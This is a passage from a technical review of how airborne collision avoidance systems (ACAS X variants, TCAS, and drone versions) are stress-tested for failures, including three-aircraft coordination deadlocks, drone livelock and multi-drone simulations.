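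If one manoeuvre in ten by each aircraft helped to bring about an NMAC, one seed in 100 would be useful for both aircraft in a pair, but only one in 1,000 for all three aircraft. Lee and colleagues used 2,000 iterations for two aircraft and 1,000 for three, which allow about 320 and 177 seeds at the root, respectively. On average, about three of the 320 would be useful, while the 177 would probably include none. The real problem is easier, because an NMAC needs only two of the three aircraft to come close and doesn't require a helpful manoeuvre every second. Still, the three-aircraft search had more to explore and half as many iterations. Later researchers searching for failures in dense traffic divided the choices among several learning agents.

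### Comparison with plain Monte Carlo

Lee and colleagues tested whether the tree search was worthwhile by comparing it with plain Monte Carlo simulation on 100 two-aircraft encounters. Both methods ran on the same laptop for the same time, up to about 2,500 seconds per encounter. Matching the methods on time rather than on number of simulations was fair to Monte Carlo, which doesn't have to maintain a tree.

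The tree search found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in more encounters when given more time, while Monte Carlo found none at any time limit. The tree search's best paths also scored higher on average than Monte Carlo's. In a separate run with 2,000 iterations for each of 100 starting positions, the tree search found NMACs from 18 of them.

Monte Carlo found no NMACs, which may seem surprising. Judging by the computing times Lee and colleagues reported for a related test, one simulation took roughly two seconds, so Monte Carlo would have run more than 1,000 per encounter, or over 100,000 in total. At one NMAC per 5,700 encounters, that many ordinary random draws would contain about 20.

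The likely explanation is that most NMACs come from a small number of dangerous starting positions. An ordinary Monte Carlo study draws a new starting position for each run, so it occasionally draws a dangerous one, but here both methods had to use the same 100 positions. The noiseless sensors and a different version of ACAS X may also have contributed. The comparison therefore shows that the tree search is much better at finding an NMAC from a given starting position, but not that large Monte Carlo studies fail to find NMACs.

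The search is designed to choose disturbances that make an NMAC more likely, and it would probably find more NMACs with more time, so the 18 percent is not a failure rate. An unsuccessful search also doesn't show that a starting position is safe, because the search may have missed a way to reach an NMAC from it.

### Failures that only one system has

When regulators consider replacing TCAS, they also need to know whether ACAS X fails in situations that TCAS handles safely. Differential AST searches for such cases by running two simulations in parallel, one with each system. Both start from the same position and receive the same seeds.

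The score rises if an NMAC occurs with the system under test and falls if one occurs with the other system, the baseline. Without an NMAC, the score falls as the miss distance under the tested system grows and rises as the miss distance under the baseline grows. The score also includes the log-likelihoods of both paths.

The size of the bonus matters more here because a large miss under the baseline can add many points to the score. Suppose the aircraft miss each other by 600 feet with ACAS X and by 5,000 feet with TCAS. Leaving likelihoods aside, this path scores 4,400. A path with an NMAC under ACAS X and a miss of 1,000 feet under TCAS scores 1,000 plus the bonus. The bonus would have to exceed 3,400 for the path with the NMAC to score higher.

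Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft starting positions with 3,000 iterations each. They kept the ten best paths from every search, since a single search might find more than one failure. Each search took three hours on one processor, so the whole set would have taken a single processor almost a year. They then swapped the roles of the two systems and searched another 2,700 positions:

| | NMAC with ACAS X only | NMAC with TCAS only |
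|---|---|---|
| Starting positions searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Paths kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Paths with an NMAC | 28 | 39 |
| Starting positions that led to these NMACs | 10 | 22 |

The search found 39 percent more NMAC paths in which only TCAS failed than in which only ACAS X did. Counting starting positions gives a better comparison, because several paths from one search may be variations on the same failure. Only TCAS failed from 22 starting positions, compared with 10 for ACAS X. These numbers are small, so even if both kinds of failure were equally common, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 20. The result agrees with the much larger Monte Carlo studies, which provide stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer overall.

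The differences between the systems are clearer in individual encounters. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 4,800 feet per minute. TCAS alerted both aircraft early enough to prevent an NMAC, but ACAS X did not. In another, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 4,200 feet per minute. TCAS issued no RA and they passed safely. ACAS X issued both aircraft RAs to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could do so. It then strengthened the RAs in the original directions, which brought the aircraft back towards each other.

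TCAS failed in other ways. In one almost head-on encounter, it issued its first RAs just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the RAs, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded. The new manoeuvres led to a third crossing and an NMAC. ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and kept its original RAs, which resolved the conflict.

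Lee and colleagues judged all 28 ACAS X failures to be rare in real operations, even though their densities differed greatly. The encounter with the fast-climbing, turning aircraft had a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the one in which only ACAS X issued RAs. They probably judged both rare partly because the density does not include the starting position. In a third case, they could not tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions.

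The collision avoidance systems alone may not always explain the differences between the two simulations. Identical seeds produce identical pilot behaviour only until the systems issue different resolution advisories. After that, the aircraft are in different situations, and the same seed can lead to different turns or speed changes. To separate the effect of the systems from the effect of these manoeuvres, the researchers would have to replay each failure many times, with new random manoeuvres after the advisories first differ.

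The method would work the same way with three aircraft in each simulation, but Lee and colleagues applied it only to pairs. Their comparison therefore does not show whether ACAS X has failures that TCAS avoids when three aircraft converge.

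## What the search found with three aircraft

Lee and colleagues also searched for failures of ACAS X by itself in encounters among three aircraft. In the experiment described in their 2020 journal article, they took 100 starting positions from the Star model, ran 1,000 iterations of the search on each, and found NMACs from 25 of the positions. They tested version 0.8.5 of ACAS Xa, from the development stage known as Run 13.

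The search returned only the highest-scoring path from each start, so it could miss a failure if a likelier one began from the same position. The researchers grouped the NMACs by cause but do not say how many of the 25 belong to each group. The groups therefore show kinds of failure that can happen, but not what share of the total each kind makes up.

### Comparing 25 percent with 18 percent

In the two-aircraft search, which used the same prototype, 18 of 100 starts led to an NMAC. The difference is seven, and with samples of this size, chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in four.

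A wider gap would still be hard to interpret, because the two searches started from different kinds of position. The pairs came from the US encounter model and met at many angles, sometimes while turning. The Star model points all three aircraft at the same place, so the horizontal conflict exists from the start and the search mostly has to remove the vertical separation. That makes NMACs easier to find, but the three-aircraft search also had half as many iterations in which to find them.

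Three aircraft form three pairs, and an NMAC in any of them counts. If each pair independently had the 18 percent chance from the two-aircraft search, 45 percent of the three-aircraft starts would lead to an NMAC. Under the same assumption, the 25 percent found with three aircraft corresponds to 9 percent per pair. That makes three aircraft look safer than two, but this conclusion is no better supported than the conclusion that they are less safe.

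A fair comparison would keep the Star starts, take one aircraft away and give both searches the same number of iterations.

### The deadlock, second by second

In several of the NMACs, conflicting coordination messages left all three aircraft with a multi-threat RA at the same vertical rate. They kept closing horizontally without gaining vertical separation.

Lee and colleagues plot one such encounter, at altitudes between roughly 7,200 and 7,700 feet. The first RAs were a descent for aircraft 1 and climbs for aircraft 2 and 3. At least two of the three aircraft had to share a direction, since there are only two. The RAs then changed to multi-threat advisories. Aircraft 1 and 2 had to maintain their vertical rate and aircraft 3 had to avoid descending, which has the same effect in level flight. The NMAC occurred at 38 seconds. Aircraft 2 got another ordinary climb RA, but it came either too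 late to help or after the NMAC.

The first RAs probably had little effect before they changed, because the simulated pilots respond after a delay. If a second RA arrives within two seconds of the first, the pilot skips the first one. If it arrives later, after k seconds, the pilot starts following the first RA at five seconds and switches to the second at k + 3 seconds, so the first manoeuvre lasts only k − 2 seconds. If the gap is five seconds, the pilot follows the first RA for three seconds, which moves the aircraft about 36 feet at an acceleration of a quarter of g. Even two aircraft manoeuvring in opposite directions would gain only 72 feet of separation, less than the 100 feet needed to avoid an NMAC.

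The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, but the search gave them a set of complete failures in the actual program. A developer who changes the coordination logic can replay the same encounter and see whether the aircraft now separate.

The search found deadlocks, a coordination fault, even though its score rewards NMACs and likely behaviour and includes nothing about messages. This is some evidence that it could find a coordination fault the engineers did not know about, although it apparently did not do so in this experiment.

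### An aircraft caught between two others

A second group of failures comes from lack of room. In the published example, aircraft 1 was between the other two in altitude from 10 to 36 seconds. It had to get away from aircraft 3 below while aircraft 2 closed in from above. The NMAC occurred at 39 seconds.

The RAs in this encounter were:

| Aircraft | RAs in order |
|---|---|
| 1 (middle) | Climb at 1,500 ft/min, then climb at 2,500 ft/min |
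| 2 (above) | Do not descend, then do not climb |
| 3 (below) | Descend at 1,500 ft/min, then do not climb |

The sequence for aircraft 2 suggests that it was first meant to stay above aircraft 1, and that the order later switched so that aircraft 1 would pass over it. Consistent with this, aircraft 1 stopped being the middle aircraft at 36 seconds, presumably because it climbed through aircraft 2's altitude, and the NMAC occurred three seconds later. A climb at the full 2,500 feet per minute past a level aircraft would have opened a gap of 125 feet in that time, just outside the NMAC limit, so the crossing may have failed by a small margin.

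Lee and colleagues doubt that any satisfactory resolution existed. Aircraft 2's descent had already taken away much of the space that aircraft 1 needed. Still, aircraft 2 never received an order to climb. The simulator treats both "do not descend" and "do not climb" as a vertical rate of zero, so aircraft 2 was only told to level off while aircraft 1 climbed towards it. An early climb by aircraft 2 might have left enough room, or it might have come too late to overcome the descent and the pilot's delay.

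A brute-force replay could help settle this. If each aircraft could climb, descend or stay level at the first alert, there would be 27 combinations. If all three could then choose again, together, at one of ten later moments, there would be 27 × 27 × 10 = 7,290 simulations. At about two seconds each, roughly the speed of the two-aircraft searches, they would take four hours. If none of them avoided an NMAC, the encounter would be close to hopeless for any system that gives simple vertical orders. If some did, the next question would be whether ACAS X could have picked one of them without knowing what the pilots would do next. Lee and colleagues do not report a test of this kind.

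### Failures that pairs also produce

The remaining failures resemble those in the two-aircraft search. In one two-aircraft example, several ordinary events combined. Aircraft 1 made two vertical manoeuvres before its first RA, and the aircraft turned towards each other, which shortened the time available. The system ordered aircraft 1 to climb while it was still above aircraft 2. During the five seconds before the pilot responded, the aircraft crossed in altitude, so aircraft 1 began its climb from below. A later reversal did not prevent an NMAC at 36 seconds, because the response to it was also delayed.

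Lee and colleagues saw the same kind of crossing with three aircraft. They also saw pilots who briefly manoeuvred against their RA, and aircraft that suddenly dived or climbed towards another. They write that the third aircraft typically made matters worse, but they give no figures. One plausible reason is that a third aircraft may occupy the airspace needed for a reversal, the usual remedy for a mistimed crossing.

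One kind of failure appeared only with two aircraft. In the published example, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast, and they met nearly head-on. Lee and colleagues attribute the absence of such cases among three aircraft to the Star model. Its aircraft all start out heading for the centre, and a hard turn would presumably take them away from the meeting point. The absence of these cases therefore doesn't show whether three aircraft cope better with turns.

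The kinds of failure can be sorted by whether pairwise testing could have revealed them:

| Failure | Found with two aircraft | Found with three aircraft | Could a two-aircraft test show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination deadlock | No | Yes | No, a cycle needs three aircraft |
| Aircraft caught between two others | No | Yes | No |
| Crossing in altitude during the pilot's delay | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the effect of a third aircraft |
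| Pilot first manoeuvres against the RA | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the effect of a third aircraft |
| Sudden aggressive manoeuvre | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the effect of a third aircraft |
| Fast turn combined with fast climb or descent | Yes | No | Yes |

Two aircraft near the ground can produce something similar to what the second row describes, with terrain below one aircraft and an intruder above it. The similarity is only partial because terrain does not manoeuvre or send coordination messages.

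The researchers could have sorted the 25 NMACs more reliably by checking whether each one needed the third aircraft. They could have replayed each NMAC with the uninvolved aircraft still flying but invisible to the other two systems. Keeping it in the simulation would leave the sequence of random numbers unchanged. If the NMAC still happened, pairwise testing could have found it. If it disappeared, the third aircraft had caused it, even if the failure looked like an ordinary mistimed crossing.

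These failures need different fixes. For sudden manoeuvres, Lee and colleagues suggest that ACAS X could intervene earlier, but they warn that this would mean more alerts in the far more common encounters where nothing goes wrong. Earlier alerts would also help an aircraft caught between two others, because it has further to go to get clear. They would help much less with a deadlock, because three systems that alert ten seconds sooner can still form the same cycle, and the extra time helps only if something then breaks it.

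### Whether cost fusion was to blame

ACAS X handles several aircraft through utility fusion and pairwise coordination, and either could fail. Lee and colleagues trace the deadlock to coordination, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a coordination message adds a cost of 1,000 to the vertical direction it forbids, and an aircraft must obey "do not climb" from one neighbour and "do not descend" from the other. Climbing then costs at least 1,000 against the first neighbour and descending at least 1,000 against the second, so min-max and min-sum fusion both give each manoeuvre a cost of at least 1,000. Either rule will choose level flight unless that is also extremely costly. A better fusion rule could not resolve the deadlock, because the messages do not include how the other two aircraft have coordinated with each other.

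TCAS does not fuse costs, yet its developers were working on the same deadlock. This is further evidence that the deadlock can occur without fusion, though fusion may contribute to other failures.

The case of the aircraft caught between two others is less clear. Aircraft 1 may have been committed to a climb away from aircraft 3 before the system counted aircraft 2 as a threat. That would be a known weakness of how ACAS X fuses costs, but the same RAs could also have come from coordination or from a situation with no good choice.

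The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because Lee and colleagues could see the program's RAs but not the costs behind them. The developers, who had access to the internal logic, could have replayed the seeds and recorded, second by second, the cost of each manoeuvre against each intruder and the messages in force. Lee and colleagues reported their results to the development team, but the article contains no such analysis.

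### What the likelihoods mean

The deadlock example has a likelihood of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, and the caught-aircraft example has a likelihood of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. These figures are densities, so the first is not a chance of about one in 1.7 million. Lee and colleagues call this kind of figure an unnormalised measure of likelihood.

The numbers depend on the units used for turn rate. A probability density for turn rate is 57.3 times as large when expressed per radian per second as when expressed per degree per second. If the simulator multiplies in one such density per aircraft per second, a 38-second path with three aircraft includes 114 of them, and switching from degrees to radians would multiply the result by about 10²⁰⁰ without changing the encounter.

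Likelihood ratios are safer between paths of the same length, because the units cancel. By the published figures, the deadlock path is 5.8 billion times as likely as the other, but that ratio depends partly on the choice of units because the other path is one second longer. On the same assumption, the extra second adds three more turn-rate densities. Switching from degrees to radians would therefore multiply the longer path's likelihood by an extra 57.3³, or about 188,000, and reduce the ratio to about 31,000. The deadlock path would still rank first.

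The ranking suggests that the deadlock needed less unusual flying than the other example. That is plausible, since the deadlock comes from the systems' own messages, while the other failure needed an aircraft to descend at a bad moment. But it is hard to say how normal the flying in the deadlock was without knowing the likelihood of an ordinary, uneventful path from the same starting position. If such paths typically scored around 10⁻⁶, the pilots in the deadlock would have been flying quite normally.

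Comparisons with the two-aircraft results are even less reliable, because the number of aircraft also differs. The mistimed crossing described above is not necessarily rarer than the deadlock, even though its likelihood, 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, is about 100 billion times smaller.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless call the deadlock very rare. They may well be right, since three aircraft seldom converge, but the search does not establish that. Doing so would require counting deadlocks in encounters drawn from real traffic. Asmar's set of 1.39 million radar-based encounters between three ACAS X aircraft shows that this is feasible. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 such encounters ended in a deadlock, a simple random sample of that size would contain about 139 deadlocks, easily enough to measure the rate. The simulator would only need to record when all three aircraft received a multi-threat RA at once.

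### Later versions of ACAS Xa

The developers kept changing ACAS Xa after Run 13. At a standards meeting in September 2016, a working group presented the final Run 15, which significantly outperformed TCAS on all key measures, according to RTCA's meeting summary (2016). Another group reported on coordination work, including compatibility with a separate standard for drones, changes to surveillance messages, and "shadow" RAs, in which an aircraft sends a coordination message without showing its own pilot an RA. The three-aircraft deadlock does not appear in the summary, but this is weak evidence either way because the groups did their detailed work elsewhere.

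Lee and colleagues' differential search against TCAS covered only two-aircraft encounters. It used Run 15 (version 0.10.3), the same version as the large Monte Carlo studies. The three-aircraft failures come from an older version, so they cannot be compared directly with the NMAC rates from those studies. The later searches also did not check whether the deadlock remained. The obvious test would have been to rerun the three-aircraft encounters on the newer version, first with the old seeds and then with a new search, in case a fix had moved the problem elsewhere.

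Katz and colleagues still described pairwise coordination in 2025, so it has survived in some form, and any repair had to work within it. The committee responsible for the standard was reviewing comments on revision A in March 2023, according to minutes from RTCA (2023), and the revised logic may behave differently again with three aircraft.

An average risk ratio would not show whether a repair had worked, because ACAS Xa could do better than TCAS in multi-aircraft simulations and still have a rare deadlock that TCAS shares. EUROCONTROL's simulated encounters might have missed some risks, so it recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service. Monitoring could detect a real deadlock from the aircraft's RA reports, but multi-threat encounters are so rare that a deadlock could take a very long time to appear.

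## How ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu were tested for drones

ACAS Xa can only order climbs and descents, so an airliner with one aircraft above it and another below may be unable to avoid both. ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu can also order turns, which drones need because many of them climb slowly. Katz and colleagues describe the vertical advisories of both systems as a restricted set with lower target rates. But turns can create new conflicts, and most tests of the drone systems have involved only two aircraft.

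### Separate tables for turning and climbing

ACAS Xu has one cost table for climbs and descents and another for turns. The inputs to the turn table are the intruder's range, bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the current advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Stroeve (2025) explains in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that the designers considered a combined table intractable, so no part of the system optimises turns and climbs together. Even the separate tables take up 5 gigabytes, compared with 80 megabytes for ACAS Xa.

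ACAS Xu can order a turn, a climb or descent, or both at once. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project*, which studied how to display these orders to remote pilots, calls the combination a blended advisory.

The min-max fusion that Katz and colleagues describe also works for turns. If one intruder is close on the right and another is farther away on the left, the system turns left. If they are equally far away and fusion yields no turn, the vertical table may still offer a climb over both. But because the tables are separate, the system can miss the best escape when it is to climb over one intruder while turning behind another. Neither table contains that combination, so the system will order it only if the climb and the turn each have the lowest cost in their own table.

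Turns are also harder to coordinate than climbs and descents, because the right turns depend on the geometry of the encounter. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, but in an overtake they should turn opposite ways. Katz and colleagues say the best choice is less clear when paths cross. Xu therefore has another table, which the aircraft with the lower address uses to choose between sending "do not turn left" and "do not turn right".

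These pairwise rules can contradict each other when there are three aircraft. Suppose drone B is overtaking drone C, and drone A is approaching both head-on. A should turn the same way as B and the same way as C, so B and C would have to turn the same way too, but the overtake requires them to turn opposite ways. Three drones can satisfy the rules for all three pairs only if none or exactly two of the pairs call for opposite turns. This is a deduction from the rules, not a test result, and a drone in this position might still be able to climb or descend.

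Drones also need other sensors, because some of the aircraft they meet have no transponder. Xu can detect these aircraft with an on-board radar. Its developers had too few radar recordings of drone encounters to build a model, so, according to Stroeve, they also used models of encounters between piloted aircraft.

### NASA's search for failures in ACAS sXu

Small drones can safely pass much closer to each other than airliners can, so NASA's stress test of an sXu prototype used a smaller failure volume. This was the small near mid-air collision (sNMAC), in which two aircraft come within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. It has about 1/670 the volume of an ordinary NMAC.

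Drones also need less time to escape. A drone that accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity gains 15 feet in about two seconds, or about three seconds including a one-second response delay. An airliner whose pilot responds after five seconds needs about ten and a half seconds in total to gain 100 feet. Ten drones stacked 15 feet apart would take up 135 feet of altitude, compared with 900 feet for ten airliners stacked 100 feet apart. But the drones would have to know each other's altitudes to within a few feet.

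In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues replaced the tree search of the earlier ACAS X tests with proximal policy optimisation, a form of deep reinforcement learning. It trains a neural network to choose the next disturbance from the current positions and movements of the aircraft. The network can use what it learns in one encounter in another, whereas the tree search has to begin again for every starting position. The new method performed significantly better than the tree search. The researchers also varied the aircraft dynamics and the coordination between aircraft, and sorted the sNMACs they found into categories.

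Two of the four researchers worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* lists MIT Lincoln Laboratory as the main developer of sXu and the Applied Physics Laboratory, the FAA and MITRE as co-developers. The test was therefore part of the development work, not a fully independent check.

Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, give the set-up of an sXu test and its main result. It differs from the earlier search on ACAS Xa by Lee and colleagues in several ways:

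| | ACAS Xa search | ACAS sXu search |
|---|---|---|
| Failure volume | 500 by 100 feet | 50 by 15 feet |
| Response delay | 5 seconds, then 3 seconds | 1 second |
| What the search controls | Turns, vertical rate, speed | Turns, vertical rate, forward acceleration |
| Search method | Tree search over random seeds | Trained failure policy |
| Aircraft | Two or three | Two in the published example |
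| Success in causing failures | 18 of 100 starts with two aircraft, 25 of 100 with three | 97 percent |

The 97 percent measures how well the search learned to cause failures, not how often sXu fails in normal flight. The simulated drones could accelerate at up to half of gravity, but they used only a quarter to a third of gravity when following a vertical advisory. At half of gravity, a drone covers 15 feet in 1.4 seconds, barely longer than the other drone's response delay. So some of the failures may have been impossible for any collision avoidance system to prevent.

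Lipkis and Agogino plot one example, which they call a "freeze failure". One drone receives "do not climb" and the other "do not descend". Two drones flying level at the same altitude can obey both orders without separating, which may be the reason for the name. If so, the result resembles the three-aircraft deadlock but involves only two aircraft. At their closest, the drones were 183 feet apart horizontally and about 2 feet vertically. That would be an NMAC for large aircraft but is not an sNMAC. The paper does not explain why it is counted as a failure.

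Neither the NASA abstract nor the slides mention an encounter with three drones. The tests therefore provide no public evidence on whether sXu can deadlock as ACAS Xa did, whether three drones can receive contradictory turn messages, or how often one drone's avoidance maneuver puts it in another's path. The search method could handle these cases, and Lipkis and Agogino suggest guiding it by the smallest distance between any two of the aircraft.

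In the paper that accompanies the slides, Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can mistake the tiny path likelihoods from such a search for evidence of very low risk. They propose having the trained network generate many failures, then using importance sampling to estimate the probability of failure. In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), they tested an improved version of this method on a simple simulated drone whose true failure probability was 9.9 × 10⁻¹². They estimated 8.6 × 10⁻¹² from about ten million trials. Plain random sampling would have needed more than 100 billion trials on average to find one failure. They have not applied the new version to sXu, so its actual failure probability remains unknown, even for encounters between two aircraft.

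### Sensor errors and slow pilots

The disturbances in NASA's sXu test did not include sensor error. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, simulated sensor errors and differences in how quickly and strongly pilots respond. The simulations included drones with Xu, but the NMAC probabilities are only for piloted aircraft. They come from four sets of 50,000 two-aircraft encounters in which both aircraft had TCAS or both had ACAS Xa.

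Safety studies usually simulate an encounter without altimeter error and then add a random error to the vertical miss distance. Stroeve instead put the errors into the simulation, where they could change the advisories. In one encounter with ACAS Xa, both aircraft were descending and only one pilot responded. With perfect sensors, the system reversed its advisory to a climb and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart. With sensor errors, it sometimes issued an advisory to descend faster instead, which led to an NMAC. The usual method would have missed this because it only adds a small error to the 1,376 feet.

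The table shows how much the estimated NMAC probability rose when the simulation included altimeter errors from the start:

| Encounter set | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that the developers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to simulations that used the usual shortcut. EUROCONTROL used the same shortcut when it compared Xa with TCAS, so Xa's true advantage may be smaller than the reported 16 to 24 percent. The percentages in the table can't be used to correct that figure, because the four sets don't reflect how common each type of encounter is.

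Pilot behaviour typically had a larger effect than sensor errors or the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. A slow response could be worse than none. In one encounter, the aircraft passed 450 feet apart when one pilot ignored the advisory. When the same pilot responded late, the aircraft had a near mid-air collision (NMAC), because the other aircraft had by then reversed to a climb. Drones that respond automatically should avoid much of this variation. With three aircraft, errors or delays in one could affect the other two, but the simulations included only pairs.

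### Two drones that cannot pass each other

Xu also gives a remote pilot guidance for staying "well clear" of other aircraft before a collision is imminent. Staying well clear means keeping a larger distance than the one that defines an NMAC. Stroeve simulated pairs of drones at 8,000 feet, flying straight towards a conflict at 110 or 130 knots. In the published examples, the drones manoeuvred only horizontally. At least one drone in each pair had Xu, and its pilot followed the guidance and returned to course as soon as the guidance allowed.

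When the paths crossed at 90 degrees and the pilot responded after 12 seconds, the drone turned left and right three times before passing in front of the other. This added 5.1 kilometres to its flight. With a one-second delay, meant to represent an automatic response, it still made several small turns and flew an extra 3.7 kilometres.

At 45 degrees and equal speeds, the drone never got past the other one. Each turn back towards its course recreated the conflict, so the two drones flew on side by side. Stroeve calls this a livelock, a computer science term for processes that keep reacting to each other without finishing their tasks. It also occurred with shorter delays. When both drones followed the guidance, they pushed each other away from their destinations. With sensor errors and variable delays, the drone sometimes turned behind the other and flew only 3.3 kilometres extra, but it failed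 to stay well clear.

So a faster response does not reliably prevent livelock. Waiting longer before returning to course might, because the simulated pilot's quick returns contributed to the problem. A livelock is less dangerous than a deadlock because the drones stay apart, by 1.4 kilometres in the example. In busy airspace, however, two drones that keep pushing each other off course may drift towards others, which tests with only two drones can't show.

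### Four aircraft flying to their destinations

The most direct public evidence on encounters among several drones comes from Boeing. In *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems*, Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) simulated four aircraft crossing an area about 20 kilometres wide. They compared sXu with DAIDALUS, NASA's rule-based software, which warns drones of conflicts and suggests manoeuvres. Each test was closed-loop, meaning that after avoiding each other the aircraft had to return to course and reach their destinations.

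The researchers ran 122,416 combinations of starting points and destinations. In most tests the aircraft stayed at 500 feet and could only turn. Some tests added a priority order, in which each aircraft ignored all those with lower priority. The table shows how much extra fuel the aircraft used and in what share of the combinations any two came too close, or any aircraft failed to arrive within 1,000 seconds:

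| System | Priority order | Extra fuel | Within 4,000 feet | Within 2,000 feet | Not arrived in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIDALUS | No | 9.71% | 1.4% | 0.0065% | 1.6% |
| DAIDALUS | Yes | 4.83% | 2.4% | 0.0041% | 0 |
| DAIDALUS, with climbs | Yes | 4.38% | 0.00089% | 0 | 0 |
| DAIDALUS, set to 2,000 feet | Yes | 1.3% | 90% | 11% | 0 |
| ACAS sXu | No | 20.7% | 87% | 4.1% | 0.16% |
| ACAS sXu | Yes | 10.9% | 90% | 20% | 0.0018% |

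DAIDALUS looks far safer than sXu in its normal setting, but it aims for 4,000 feet of separation and sXu for 2,000. When both aimed for 2,000 feet and used a priority order, aircraft came closer than 2,000 feet in 11 percent of combinations with DAIDALUS and 20 percent with sXu. Without the priority order, the figure for sXu was 4.1 percent, but there is no matching DAIDALUS result. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues suspect that the added order contradicts priority rules sXu already has for several aircraft.

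Allowing climbs made the largest difference. With DAIDALUS and a priority order, the share of combinations in which aircraft came within 4,000 feet fell from 2.4 percent to 0.00089 percent, or about one combination in 122,416. The researchers did not test sXu with climbs, so its poor results reflect only half of its logic.

With no avoidance system, aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other in 78.5 percent of combinations. sXu cut that risk to 5.2 percent of its original level without the priority order and 25.3 percent with it, both within the industry limit of 40 percent. But 2,000 feet is 40 times the horizontal limit for an sNMAC, so these figures do not measure near collisions. They also do not show how often an aircraft had to avoid two others at once, because any pair coming too close counted as a failure.

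The researchers also checked whether a shorter test would have been enough by stopping each simulation when the first aircraft had finished its avoidance manoeuvre and was clear of conflict. The sharpness and frequency of the manoeuvres up to that point predicted the extra fuel well, but poorly predicted whether aircraft would come within 2,000 feet of each other on the full flight (R² = 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect prediction). This is a serious limitation of standard tests that end soon after the first avoidance manoeuvre, because with several drones nearby, a return to course can start another conflict. Katz and colleagues list automatic return to course without new conflicts as ongoing work.

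### Proofs about neural-network versions

Full simulations of sXu are slow. Each Boeing run took about 78 seconds on one processor core, so a single core would need about 110 days for all 122,416 combinations. Neural networks that approximate the cost tables run faster and use less memory, but Romani de Oliveira and colleagues found none that could handle more than one intruder.

These networks became an early test case for neural network verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a network's output has a certain property for every input in a given range. For example, Katz and colleagues describe checking that a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. Such a proof covers one intruder and one decision, and it is harder to establish whether a whole encounter stays safe. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues cite a closed-loop verification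 in which Bak and Tran (2022) found that a network based on an early Xu prototype was unsafe.

Proofs for one intruder do not always hold for two. Even if the network is proven to always order a turn against either intruder alone, min-max fusion can make the drone fly straight when there is one on each side. Asmar's theorem does show that if the network provably issues no alert against either intruder alone, the fused system also issues none against both, but an alert may be needed when there are two. A useful proof would have to cover the network's output for each intruder, the fusion rule and the resulting flight paths together.

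### ACAS Xr and flight tests

Turning can be a problem for air taxis, which may have to fly in narrow corridors with traffic on either side. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* tested whether ACAS Xr, the version for rotorcraft and air taxis, could tell them to slow down or speed up instead. The speed changes were gentle, at one sixteenth of the acceleration of gravity, so an aircraft would need about 22 seconds to shift its position by 500 feet. Slowing down can delay a head-on collision but can't prevent it.

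When the own aircraft was hovering, the risk ratio against one unequipped intruder was 2.8 percent for climbs and descents, 17.2 percent for turns and 20.9 percent for speed changes. In encounters based on US radar data, speed changes alone had a risk ratio 6 to 69 times that of the other manoeuvres. Changing speed is therefore a poor substitute for leaving the corridor, at least against one intruder. The tests did not include a second intruder that would make leaving the corridor dangerous.

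Recent flight tests have also used pairs of aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* describes encounters between a remotely piloted aircraft and one intruder, with strict limits near the closest point. According to Aerospace Testing International, ACAS X behaved differently en route than in the airspace around airports. A multi-aircraft test in one setting might therefore not predict results in the other, and several aircraft are most likely to converge near airports.

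## How collision avoidance behaves in dense drone traffic

Romani de Oliveira and colleagues used only four aircraft at a time in their tests. Other researchers have simulated airspace where thousands of drones take off every hour, so one manoeuvre can affect the next encounter.

### Planning, monitoring and last-second avoidance

Drone operators do not intend to rely on collision avoidance alone. Unmanned aircraft system traffic management (UTM) is a set of shared digital services that plan and separate drone flights without conventional air traffic control. Together with on-board systems, it gives three layers of protection:

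| Layer | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, or strategic deconfliction | Before take-off | Operators share planned routes and times, and change any that overlap |
| Separation in flight | During the flight | Services check whether drones keep to their plans, and operators or software respond if one does not |
| Last-second avoidance | Seconds before a possible collision | An on-board system such as ACAS sXu orders a manoeuvre |

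The middle layer is the least developed of the three in the US trials. In a briefing for industry, the FAA listed conformance monitoring, which checks whether drones keep to their plans, as a service for "situational awareness". It warns operators about a stray drone but does not steer other drones around it.

Testing one layer reveals little about the others. If planning works perfectly, the on-board systems never have to act, so thousands of uneventful flights provide no evidence about how those systems would perform.

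### How dense the simulated traffic was

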